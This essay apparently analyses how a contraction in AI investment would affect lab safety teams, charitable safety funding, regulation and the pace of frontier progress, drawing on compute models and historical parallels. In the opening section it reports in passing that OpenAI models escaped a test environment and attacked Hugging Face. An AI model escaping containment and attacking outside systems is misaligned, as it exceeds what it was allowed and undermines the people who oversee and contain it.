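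OpenAI's July reorganisation placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that it was the second such merger in less than two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models and releases. He may be right, since a separate team can easily learn of a product too late to change it. But an executive who answers for both research and safety has to weigh delaying a release against her own research goals.

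OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the team still exists and that leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology report to its head of safety. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle these areas, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

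Pressure to release products explains the OpenAI cases better than a shortage of money, which can't be blamed for any of them. 苗 quotes Chen as telling staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. A contraction could relieve this pressure if labs trained fewer models, but it could also make it worse, since a company that cannot raise money needs new sales.

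### What a company short of money cuts first

Twitter was in financial difficulty when it made its cuts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt, and a week later he dismissed about half the employees. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said his department had lost about 15% of its staff, but Musk cut almost the whole team that studied whether Twitter's algorithms were biased or harmful.

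Twitter kept more of the people who removed illegal posts than of its algorithm researchers, because losing the former could quickly get it into trouble with advertisers and the law, while nobody outside would notice for some time that the researchers had gone. But trust and safety staff were not protected for long. By May 2023 the company had 30% fewer of them and 80% fewer safety engineers, according to figures it gave to Australia's online safety regulator. Money was only part of the reason, since Musk also disagreed with much of what these staff had been doing.

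AI labs do both kinds of safety work. Filters that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon are closer to Twitter's moderation, while research on how to control future models is closer to the study of its algorithms. If labs followed Twitter's pattern, they would keep the filters and cut the research, although the research matters more if models keep improving.

Monitoring may also survive because it needs few people. IT之家 reports that an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. But a lab would still need researchers to find out what the monitors miss.

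Researchers who lose their jobs can continue their work if another lab hires them. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and built a new alignment team there. Andrea Vallone, who founded a safety research team at OpenAI, later moved to Anthropic too. In a general contraction, fewer labs would be hiring, and grant-funded organisations might be short of money at the same time.

### What might protect safety work

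The law requires some safety work. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of one member of the 300-person team in the example. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with Anthropic's current revenue of $68 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion, more than four times the cost of the whole team.

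These laws mostly protect the work they require, such as tests, reports and security measures. A lab could comply and still close a team that studied how to control much more capable models. To protect that research, lawmakers could require labs to reserve a share of their computing for safety, one of the options Anthropic discussed, according to EconoTimes.

Customers want some of the same things as safety teams. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts needs to know that the agent will follow instructions, keep data private and ignore hidden commands on web pages. Researchers developed some of the methods that make chatbots useful, including training on people's ratings of answers, partly for safety. Work like this should survive a contraction because it helps sell the product. But a lab that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to one that does not.

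The founders' commitments matter most at Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. The founders also have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside investors therefore cannot easily force them to cut safety work after a fall in the share price.

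Anthropic's founders could still decide to cut safety funding themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has also had to choose between safety projects when it had plenty of money. According to its list of changes, in May 2026 it delayed the first phase of some ambitious security research from mid-May to the end of September to put the resources into another safety goal. It gave the sensible reason that the other goal would do more good sooner. With less money, a lab would face more of these choices and would often decide against long-term research.

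### Safety and quality in China's car price war

Chinese carmakers provide a test of whether companies under severe price pressure make less safe products. In May 2025 Wei Jianjun, the chairman of Great Wall Motor, said that some cars had fallen in price from 220,000 yuan to 120,000 in a few years, and that no manufacturer could cut prices that much and maintain quality. He had a motive for saying so, because his company was losing customers to cheaper rivals.

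J.D. Power, which surveys car buyers, found that owners in China reported 173 problems per 100 new electric cars and plug-in hybrids in 2023 and 226 in 2025, an increase of 31%. These problems include confusing screens and poor voice controls as well as mechanical faults, so the increase is better evidence of rushed design than of danger. Carmakers were also adding more software, which gave owners more to complain about.

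The clearest safety problem came from competition over features. In February 2025 BYD began including driver assistance in most of its models at no extra charge, and rivals responded with their own offers. On 29 March a Xiaomi electric car crashed on a motorway seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system, and three students died. The crash drew attention to how carmakers advertised such systems and tested new versions on their customers. It does not show that the price war made Xiaomi's system less safe, since Xiaomi had developed it earlier and the car was not especially cheap.

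Chinese regulators responded within weeks. In April they told carmakers to stop exaggerating what driver assistance could do and to get approval before sending out some software updates. They also issued a tougher battery standard, in force since July 2026, which requires that a battery not catch fire or explode for two hours after one of its cells overheats. The old standard required only a five-minute warning before a fire put passengers in danger. Regulators made this change during the price war, although it made batteries more expensive to design.

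Cutting costs sometimes made cars safer. Carmakers switched to lithium iron phosphate batteries mainly because they were cheap, but these batteries are also less likely to catch fire than nickel-based ones. AI labs may also find savings that reduce risk. For instance, a smaller model that does only what a customer needs is cheaper to run and usually less dangerous than a frontier model.

Regulation is a weaker safeguard for AI than for electric cars. Chinese regulators can keep a car off the market until it passes a crash test, and can order a recall if it later proves dangerous. Few governments have comparable powers over a new AI model, and no test yet measures a model's safety as directly as a fire test measures a battery's. If a contraction led AI labs to shorten their own tests, it would therefore remove more of the total protection than if carmakers shortened theirs.

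### Who pays for work outside the companies

Much of the outside money also depends on AI, through the shares that donors own.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Dependence on AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, much of it from Facebook | High, through Meta and a stake in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Almost complete |
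| Anthropic's founders, staff and charitable fund | Anthropic shares | Complete until they sell |
| Governments | Taxes and borrowing | Low at first |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the main funder of AI safety outside the AI companies. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally.

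The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI's business in the restructuring of October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and for "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with AI's risks. If the stake lost 58% of its value, it would still be worth about $55 billion, more than twice the amount promised. But OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so the foundation might struggle to sell enough of them in a slump. If OpenAI failed, the foundation could lose nearly everything.

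Governments are the steadiest source of safety funding, though a smaller one. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. A fall in AI shares would not directly reduce such a budget, but a recession could. Governments also change priorities while markets are rising. The UK replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

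Some donors keep AI shares because the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs more money. If AI stalls, the donors will have less to give, but safety work will also need less. This works as long as share prices follow progress in AI, but prices can also fall because interest rates rise or investors demand a higher return for risk. The donors would then lose money while the models improved as fast as before. A donor with billions in AI shares may also be slow to support work that would restrict AI companies.

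### The founders' pledge after a fall

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Three weeks before the listing, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offering price it was worth $112 billion, about 40% more, only because new investors paid a higher price than the last private ones.

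The value of the founders' pledge could fall just as easily. The table applies the median 58% fall in past technology busts to that pledge and to two other sources of charitable money at Anthropic. One is the 846.8 million shares the company has put into a Public Benefit Fund. The other is the shares that staff promise to charity, which the company matches three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer staff. The staff figures are based on a TechCrunch estimate cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and adjusted to the offering price.

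| Source | At the $83 offering price | After a 58% fall, to about $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $47 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $30 billion |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | $28 billion |
| Total | $248 billion | $105 billion |

Only part of this money is meant for AI safety, and nobody has said how much. Global poverty and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. The founders have not chosen recipients or dates, and the prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for its grants either.

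If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety in equal amounts over ten years, it would provide $1.1 billion a year at the offering price and $470 million a year after the fall. Rough estimates put donors' spending on AI safety in the mid-2020s at between $100 million and $200 million a year. So a bust of ordinary size would shrink the expected boom in safety funding, but spending could still be well above its earlier level if the founders kept their promise.

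Timing is a bigger problem for organisations that plan to spend the money soon. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. If the price fell before then, they could not sell or donate those shares in time to avoid the loss. Pollard reports that charities are already preparing for a windfall, and that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health work, to $1 billion partly because it expected much more money to come. Safety organisations that hired people on the same expectation could face cuts even if they had never received an Anthropic share.

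After the restrictions end, donors can protect their gifts by selling early, though the price would fall for all holders if many sold at once. An employee can give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, and the fund can sell them and keep the cash. Later falls in Anthropic's share price would not affect that money. But such funds do not have to pay out a minimum each year, so safety groups could still wait a long time for grants. The founders can also give their shares away without losing control, since their votes come mainly from the special share, which has no claim on profits.

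### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups have already lost a major funder suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. FTX's Future Fund started in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

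After FTX collapsed, organisations that had been promised grants did not get them, and some that had already received money faced demands to return it to FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, which studied ways to make AI follow human intentions, decided to give back a grant of $1.25 million. Other funders then had many more applicants. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes for several weeks while it decided how much stricter to be about what it funded. A project that had never applied to FTX could therefore lose funding because of the collapse.

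Open Philanthropy also had less money, because Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022. The shares nearly tripled the next year, so that loss was mostly temporary, but the FTX money never came back. A safety group with a year's spending in the bank could have survived a temporary loss of funding but might still have had to shrink after a permanent one.

A fall in Anthropic's shares would probably do less damage than FTX's collapse did. FTX's donors lost nearly everything within days, whereas a 58% fall would leave Anthropic's donors with 42% of their shares' value. Charities also probably wouldn't have to return money they had already received, unless it came from fraud.

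In one respect the field is more exposed than it was in 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But relying on ten donors who all hold AI shares is nearly as risky as relying on one. AI shares don't always move together, and Anthropic's rose when OpenAI's sales disappointed investors. In a general contraction, though, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff would all have less to give. A safety group could reduce the risk by asking donors for several years' money in advance and keeping it in cash.

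### Would a crash help or hurt regulation?

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects that a crash would also make politicians listen less to safety advocates. Many AI policy experts built their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. If share prices collapsed, politicians might conclude that these experts had fallen for hype, even if the models were still improving. Policies against catastrophic risks would suffer most, because the case for them depends on AI becoming very powerful. Leicht fears that populist attacks on the technology would replace careful rules, and advises advocates to keep quiet for a while after a crash.

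In *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, the activist Remmelt Ellen argues that a crash would be an opportunity, because labs short of money would have less power to resist restrictions, and journalists and the public would turn against them. He wants donors to fund a movement before a crash, led by experienced organisers from outside the AI safety community. It could bring together artists, privacy campaigners, families harmed by deepfakes and others who already have complaints about AI.

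Ellen also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, which is why he wants a campaign built on other grievances. They disagree about whether restrictions won that way would make AI safer. Limits on data centres would slow the training of new models even if safety wasn't the reason for the limits. Stronger copyright or labour laws would cost the labs money but would not make anyone test a model for dangerous abilities.

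Commenters on Ellen's post doubted that the labs would become so weak. They expected large companies to buy the failed ones, people to keep using AI, and most of the anger to come from investors who had known the risks. One pointed out that a slump would make computing cheap. Ellen agreed, but worried that researchers could use the spare chips to develop new kinds of models. He was also writing when OpenAI was worth $300 billion and both it and Anthropic were losing more than $5 billion a year. Anthropic now has about $210 billion in cash, which makes it much harder to weaken than it was then.

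Crashes have often led to new laws. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, gave the example of the safeguards that President Franklin Roosevelt created after the Great Depression. Those laws mainly protected savers and investors, as did the stricter rules for company accounts that Congress passed in 2002, after the accounting scandals that followed the dot-com crash. After an AI crash, lawmakers might concentrate on data-centre debt and misleading share offerings and do nothing about how labs test their models. Britain's law on electric lighting after the 1882 crash did restrict the technology itself, but a rival industry had backed the law.

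The political case for safety would also depend on what caused the crash. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, politicians would have some grounds to give safety less attention. If lenders pulled back while the models kept getting better, advocates could point to what the models were doing. The autumn of 2026 looked more like the second case.

Political pressure on AI companies can also come before a crash, as it did with the midterm elections of November 2026. Advocates who wait for a crash to push for new rules could therefore miss an earlier chance, while the labs are still rich.

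## How far less money would slow frontier development

If spending on AI chips falls, companies can keep running the chips they already have. Suppose the labs together have 100 units of compute, buy 60 more in a year and retire 10. They end the year with 150. If they buy only 30, they end it with 120. Growth slows from 50% to 20%, and their total compute shrinks only if they buy fewer than 10 units.

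The gap widens if purchases stay low. Suppose the labs retire a tenth of their stock each year. To grow by 50% again, from 150 to 225, they would have to buy 90 units in the second year. If they bought 30 again, they would go from 120 to 138 and have 39% less computing than planned. Even 60 units a year would not keep growth at 50%. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, but a lab that wants to keep growing at the same rate usually still has to spend more every year.

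The leading labs have been growing much faster than in this example. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If OpenAI had added only half as much capacity that year, its total would still have grown 2.8-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

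### What happens to the installed chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the cloud companies would keep the chips if either lab stopped paying. The chips already installed therefore protect the industry's progress better than they protect any one lab.

The owners would lose less by keeping the chips running than by switching them off, as long as the rent more than covered the running costs. In the earlier example of a $50 billion data centre, running costs make up only $5 billion of the $18.5 billion yearly cost, and the owner has already spent the rest. Rents could therefore fall by more than 70% before the data centre closed.

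If funding fell, a lab that still had money could rent chips that others had given up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most capacity together probably used less than half. One of them could therefore double its computing capacity using existing chips.

Labs can also get more work from the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from more work per unit of computing. Some of that gain may depend on newer hardware, so the gain would probably be smaller if hardware purchases stopped.

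### Serving customers or training models

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development, including training, and about half to answer users' requests. A lab with the same split could increase its research computing by 20% by moving a tenth of its total computing from users to research. It could free up that computing by tightening usage limits or giving customers a smaller model.

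Reinforcement learning is easier to move than the initial training of a large model, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into running the model, as it does when serving customers.

A lab could also protect its next model by cutting experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024 paid for the final training of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and 22.6% at MiniMax, both much smaller labs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A lab with OpenAI's proportions could cut its research computing by 40% and still have about six times what its final training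 runs needed. Its next model might then arrive on time, but later models would suffer from the missing experiments.

However, a lab short of cash might move chips from research to customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, who paid it $4.5 billion. Each dollar of computing for customers brought in about $1.67 that year. If Anthropic had moved $1 billion of computing from research to customers and sold it at the same rate, it would have reduced its $5.2 billion loss by almost a third and its research computing by about a quarter.

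This works only if customers are waiting. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. But OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn suggests that not every lab could easily sell more. If lenders pull back while customers are waiting, a lab has reason to postpone research and serve those customers. A lab whose customers leave has spare chips for research, if it can still pay for them.

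Small labs have less choice about what to cut. Research took about 79% of MiniMax's computing budget and 95% of Z.ai's in the periods they disclosed, so neither could cut computing much without cutting research.

### How progress depends on computing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

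Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what would happen to this trend if labs' computing grew more slowly. It has two equations:

- time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)
- change in *A* over time ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*C* is the computing a lab uses to train a model, and *E* is the computing it uses for experiments. *A* measures how efficient its algorithms are. If *A* doubles, a lab can train an equally good model with half the chips. *F* turns this combined total into a time horizon. A higher *β* means finding new ideas gets harder more quickly, and a higher *λ* means extra experiments speed up research more.

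In this model, progress in algorithms also requires chips, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments. When computing grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues use a ratio of about 0.95, so almost half of all progress comes from algorithms. Because that half also depends on computing, if the growth rate of computing halves, for instance from quadrupling each year to doubling each year, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

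The model requires each doubling of training compute to multiply the time horizon by the same factor, which the researchers estimate at about 1.37. They tested this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups compared, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their chips. But the improvement levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

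Whitfill and colleagues estimated delays using OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They also tried other assumptions.

| Version | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Only computing limits research | AI completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the trend suggests |
| With human researchers | Staff numbers keep growing by 60% a year | Halving the growth of computing slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50% |
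| With diminishing returns | Each doubling of training computing helps less than the one before | AI reaches week-long tasks seven years late instead of two |

Harder tasks suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after computing slows.

The dates in the table already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and it now doubles almost twice as fast. OpenAI has also raised its forecast of computing costs since then.

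The faster progress is also a problem for the theory. OpenAI's total computing roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so growth in the time horizon accelerated while growth in computing held steady. Labs may have found a better use for their chips in reinforcement learning, or AI may have begun to speed up the research. The rule that half the growth in computing gives half the progress is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it isn't established.

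### From day-long to month-long tasks

The time horizon has to double about 2.6 times to go from 27 hours to 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That takes about 9 months at the current pace and about 19 months at half that pace. On these figures, a funding contraction that halved the growth of computing would delay month-long tasks from late summer 2027 to mid-2028.

The current time horizon is less certain than the pace at which it is growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If so, the true current horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours, and reaching a one-month horizon could take from 5 to 14 months at the current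 pace.

Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time task length grew by the same factor. The illustration assumes that this steady rise continues up to month-long tasks.

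A model that completes a month-long test task may still be unable to do a month of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and that the times given for humans are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September at an 80% success rate, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. He discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but that would have to be true of a great many to close the gap. A ten-month delay on the benchmark could therefore mean a much longer or shorter delay in useful work.

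### AI researchers need chips too

AI now does part of the labs' research, which could reduce or increase the effect of scarce computing power. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

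Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends and also simulated AI speeding up its own development, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will be an AI in 2027 that a lab would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 below 4%.

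If they are right, a contraction that began in 2027 might come too late to matter much. AI could keep finding better algorithms on the chips it already had, and each improvement would help it find the next. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't happen, so the long delays they project aren't evidence against it.

But AI researchers, unlike human ones, need computing to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. A lab that loses computing would lose some of this labour too. In the Whitfill model, human staff slightly reduce the slowdown because their numbers keep growing when computing does not, but AI staff would not have this effect.

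A small extension of the model shows what happens if AI agents do all the research work. Better algorithms let a lab run more agents on the same chips, and the agents then find more improvements. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that labour accounts for 0.67 of the input to research at OpenAI, and computing for the rest. The growth rate of algorithms then becomes:

growth of computing × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.67 × 0.95)

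With AI researchers, this is 2.6 times the growth rate of computing, instead of 0.95 times. Total progress would be about 1.85 times as fast, but halving the growth of computing would still halve that speed. The lab would therefore lose almost twice as much progress from the same cut as it would without AI researchers.

The result would change completely if the true value of 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, were above 1, because algorithms would then improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The 0.64 figure could be too low because the extension counts better AI as more workers and ignores the possibility that they also become cleverer. A researcher with good judgement wastes fewer experiments, which matters most when chips are scarce.

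The models are still weakest at judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks.

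*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much Anthropic's progress depends on new chips. For now, using AI to do research probably makes a shortage of computing more harmful to progress, but this could reverse quickly if the models learned to choose good experiments.

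### Research in past downturns

These models do not cover what investors and managers choose to stop funding. *Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) studied venture capital, the money that specialist investors put into young companies. In the two months after Covid-19 reached the United States, early-stage deals fell by 38%, while later-stage deals changed little. Among American patents from 1976 to 2017, those from venture-backed companies during recessions had fewer citations from later patents and weaker links to basic science. The decline in quality was greater among start-ups with early-stage backers.

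The 38% measures a sudden pause. Venture investment recovered within a year and then boomed, so a long contraction could do more damage.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, compared American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more when they listed and had more patents and citations. Investor carelessness alone would not explain why the successes were better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that plentiful money lets investors try unusual ideas, because a promising company can expect to raise more later.

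These studies apply best to AI companies that do not yet exist. A contraction could stop a start-up with a new way to train models, and the loss would go unnoticed. The studies are less relevant to Google or Anthropic, which are long past their first funding round. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier research, since labs keep many of their best methods secret.

Evidence on larger companies suggests that the effect of having less money depends on a company's age and where its money comes from. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) covers listed American technology companies from 1990 to 2004. Research spending at young companies depended strongly on their cash flow and the money they could raise by selling shares, but at mature companies it did not. Changes in funding for the young companies could explain most of the rise in American research spending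 in the 1990s. OpenAI resembles the young companies, while Google is more like the mature ones.

*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) compared companies in American counties with different levels of bank distress. In the worst-hit counties, companies produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. National innovation held up better because many research companies were in healthier counties or needed less capital. AI research needs enormous amounts of capital and only a handful of labs lead it, so the total effect of a funding shortage would depend heavily on which of those labs ran short.

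Morck argues that manias make up for underinvestment in research, which implies that a contraction could cost society more than it saved investors. He cites estimates that companies earn 10% to 15% on their research, while society as a whole earns well over 40%. One study of the computer industry put the gap at 49 to 62 percentage points. The results of the research also outlast the crash, as power grids did after 1929.

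However, these are average returns, and a contraction would mainly cut the research that labs value least. This fits Morck's own account, in which the social return on research by listed companies fell from the mid-1990s as money flooded in, then stabilised after the crash of 2000. Frontier labs also repeat some of each other's secret experiments, and society gains little from paying for the same discovery several times. If faster AI development increases the risk of a catastrophe, the social return on some of it could be negative.

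### A squeeze, a halt and a crash

The slowdown would depend on how deep the contraction was and which labs it reached. The table applies the main Whitfill model to a lab whose computing has been quadrupling every year, roughly as OpenAI's did. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing about fourfold a year. The calculation scales the model to METR's current doubling time and assumes that doubling the computing for experiments initially doubles the speed of research. It leaves out any extra speed from AI researchers.

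| Scenario | The lab's computing | Time from 27-hour to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No contraction | Quadruples every year | 9 months |
| Mild squeeze | The lab buys a quarter less than it needs to quadruple | 11 months |
| Two-year halt | Stays level for two years, then quadruples every year again | About 30 months |
| Crash, strong survivor | Doubles at once with failed rivals' chips, then stays level | About 15 months |
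| Crash, weakened lab | Research computing halves for two years, then quadruples every year again | About 33 months |

A mild funding squeeze would look much like the autumn of 2026, when neoclouds and new developers struggled to borrow but the largest companies could still raise money. The leading labs might not slow down, since they could buy or rent chips that weaker companies had given up. Most of the lost progress would be work by start-ups that never launched.

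A two-year halt in new construction would slow progress much more, though not immediately. Companies would probably finish data centres that were nearly complete, so computing could keep growing for some months. After that, labs would still find better algorithms, but more slowly as the easy improvements ran out. In the calculation, the time horizon reaches only about 80 hours after two years without new computing, compared with more than 2,700 hours on the current trend. The 2,700-hour figure should not be taken literally, since METR has no tasks remotely that long.

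The effect of a halt would also depend on its cause. If politicians stopped new data centres but investors still had money, labs could put newer chips into existing buildings. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's computing per gigawatt of power rose by almost 80% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the halt came because lenders stopped lending, many companies could not afford to replace chips that still worked.

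A crash with bankruptcies would widen the gaps between labs. Suppose OpenAI had failed at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had acquired half of its computing capacity. Anthropic's own capacity would have risen by 73%, equal to almost five months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. A strong survivor could also hire the failed lab's researchers and win its customers. Surplus data centres would make computing cheaper, much as surplus factories made batteries cheaper.

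The survivor might still choose to go more slowly, because it would have fewer rivals to keep up with and its shareholders might want profits before larger experiments. A weakened lab would have less choice about slowing down. The table assumes that such a lab protects its final training runs and cuts only its experiments. If it halved both, it would need about a year and a half of algorithmic progress to train a model as good as its last one.

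Recovery from a crash could take longer than the two years in the table. Chipmakers and power equipment makers would cut production or cancel new factories, and restarting those supply chains would take time even after investors returned. If investors stayed away for a decade, cheap second-hand chips would help for a few years and then wear out.

Followers would probably slow less than the leaders, because copying a method that works takes fewer experiments than discovering it. In mid-2026 the best openly available models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index. If a halt delayed the leaders by 20 months, some developers of open models could catch up, and more companies would have frontier-level models even though the frontier had advanced less than it otherwise would have.
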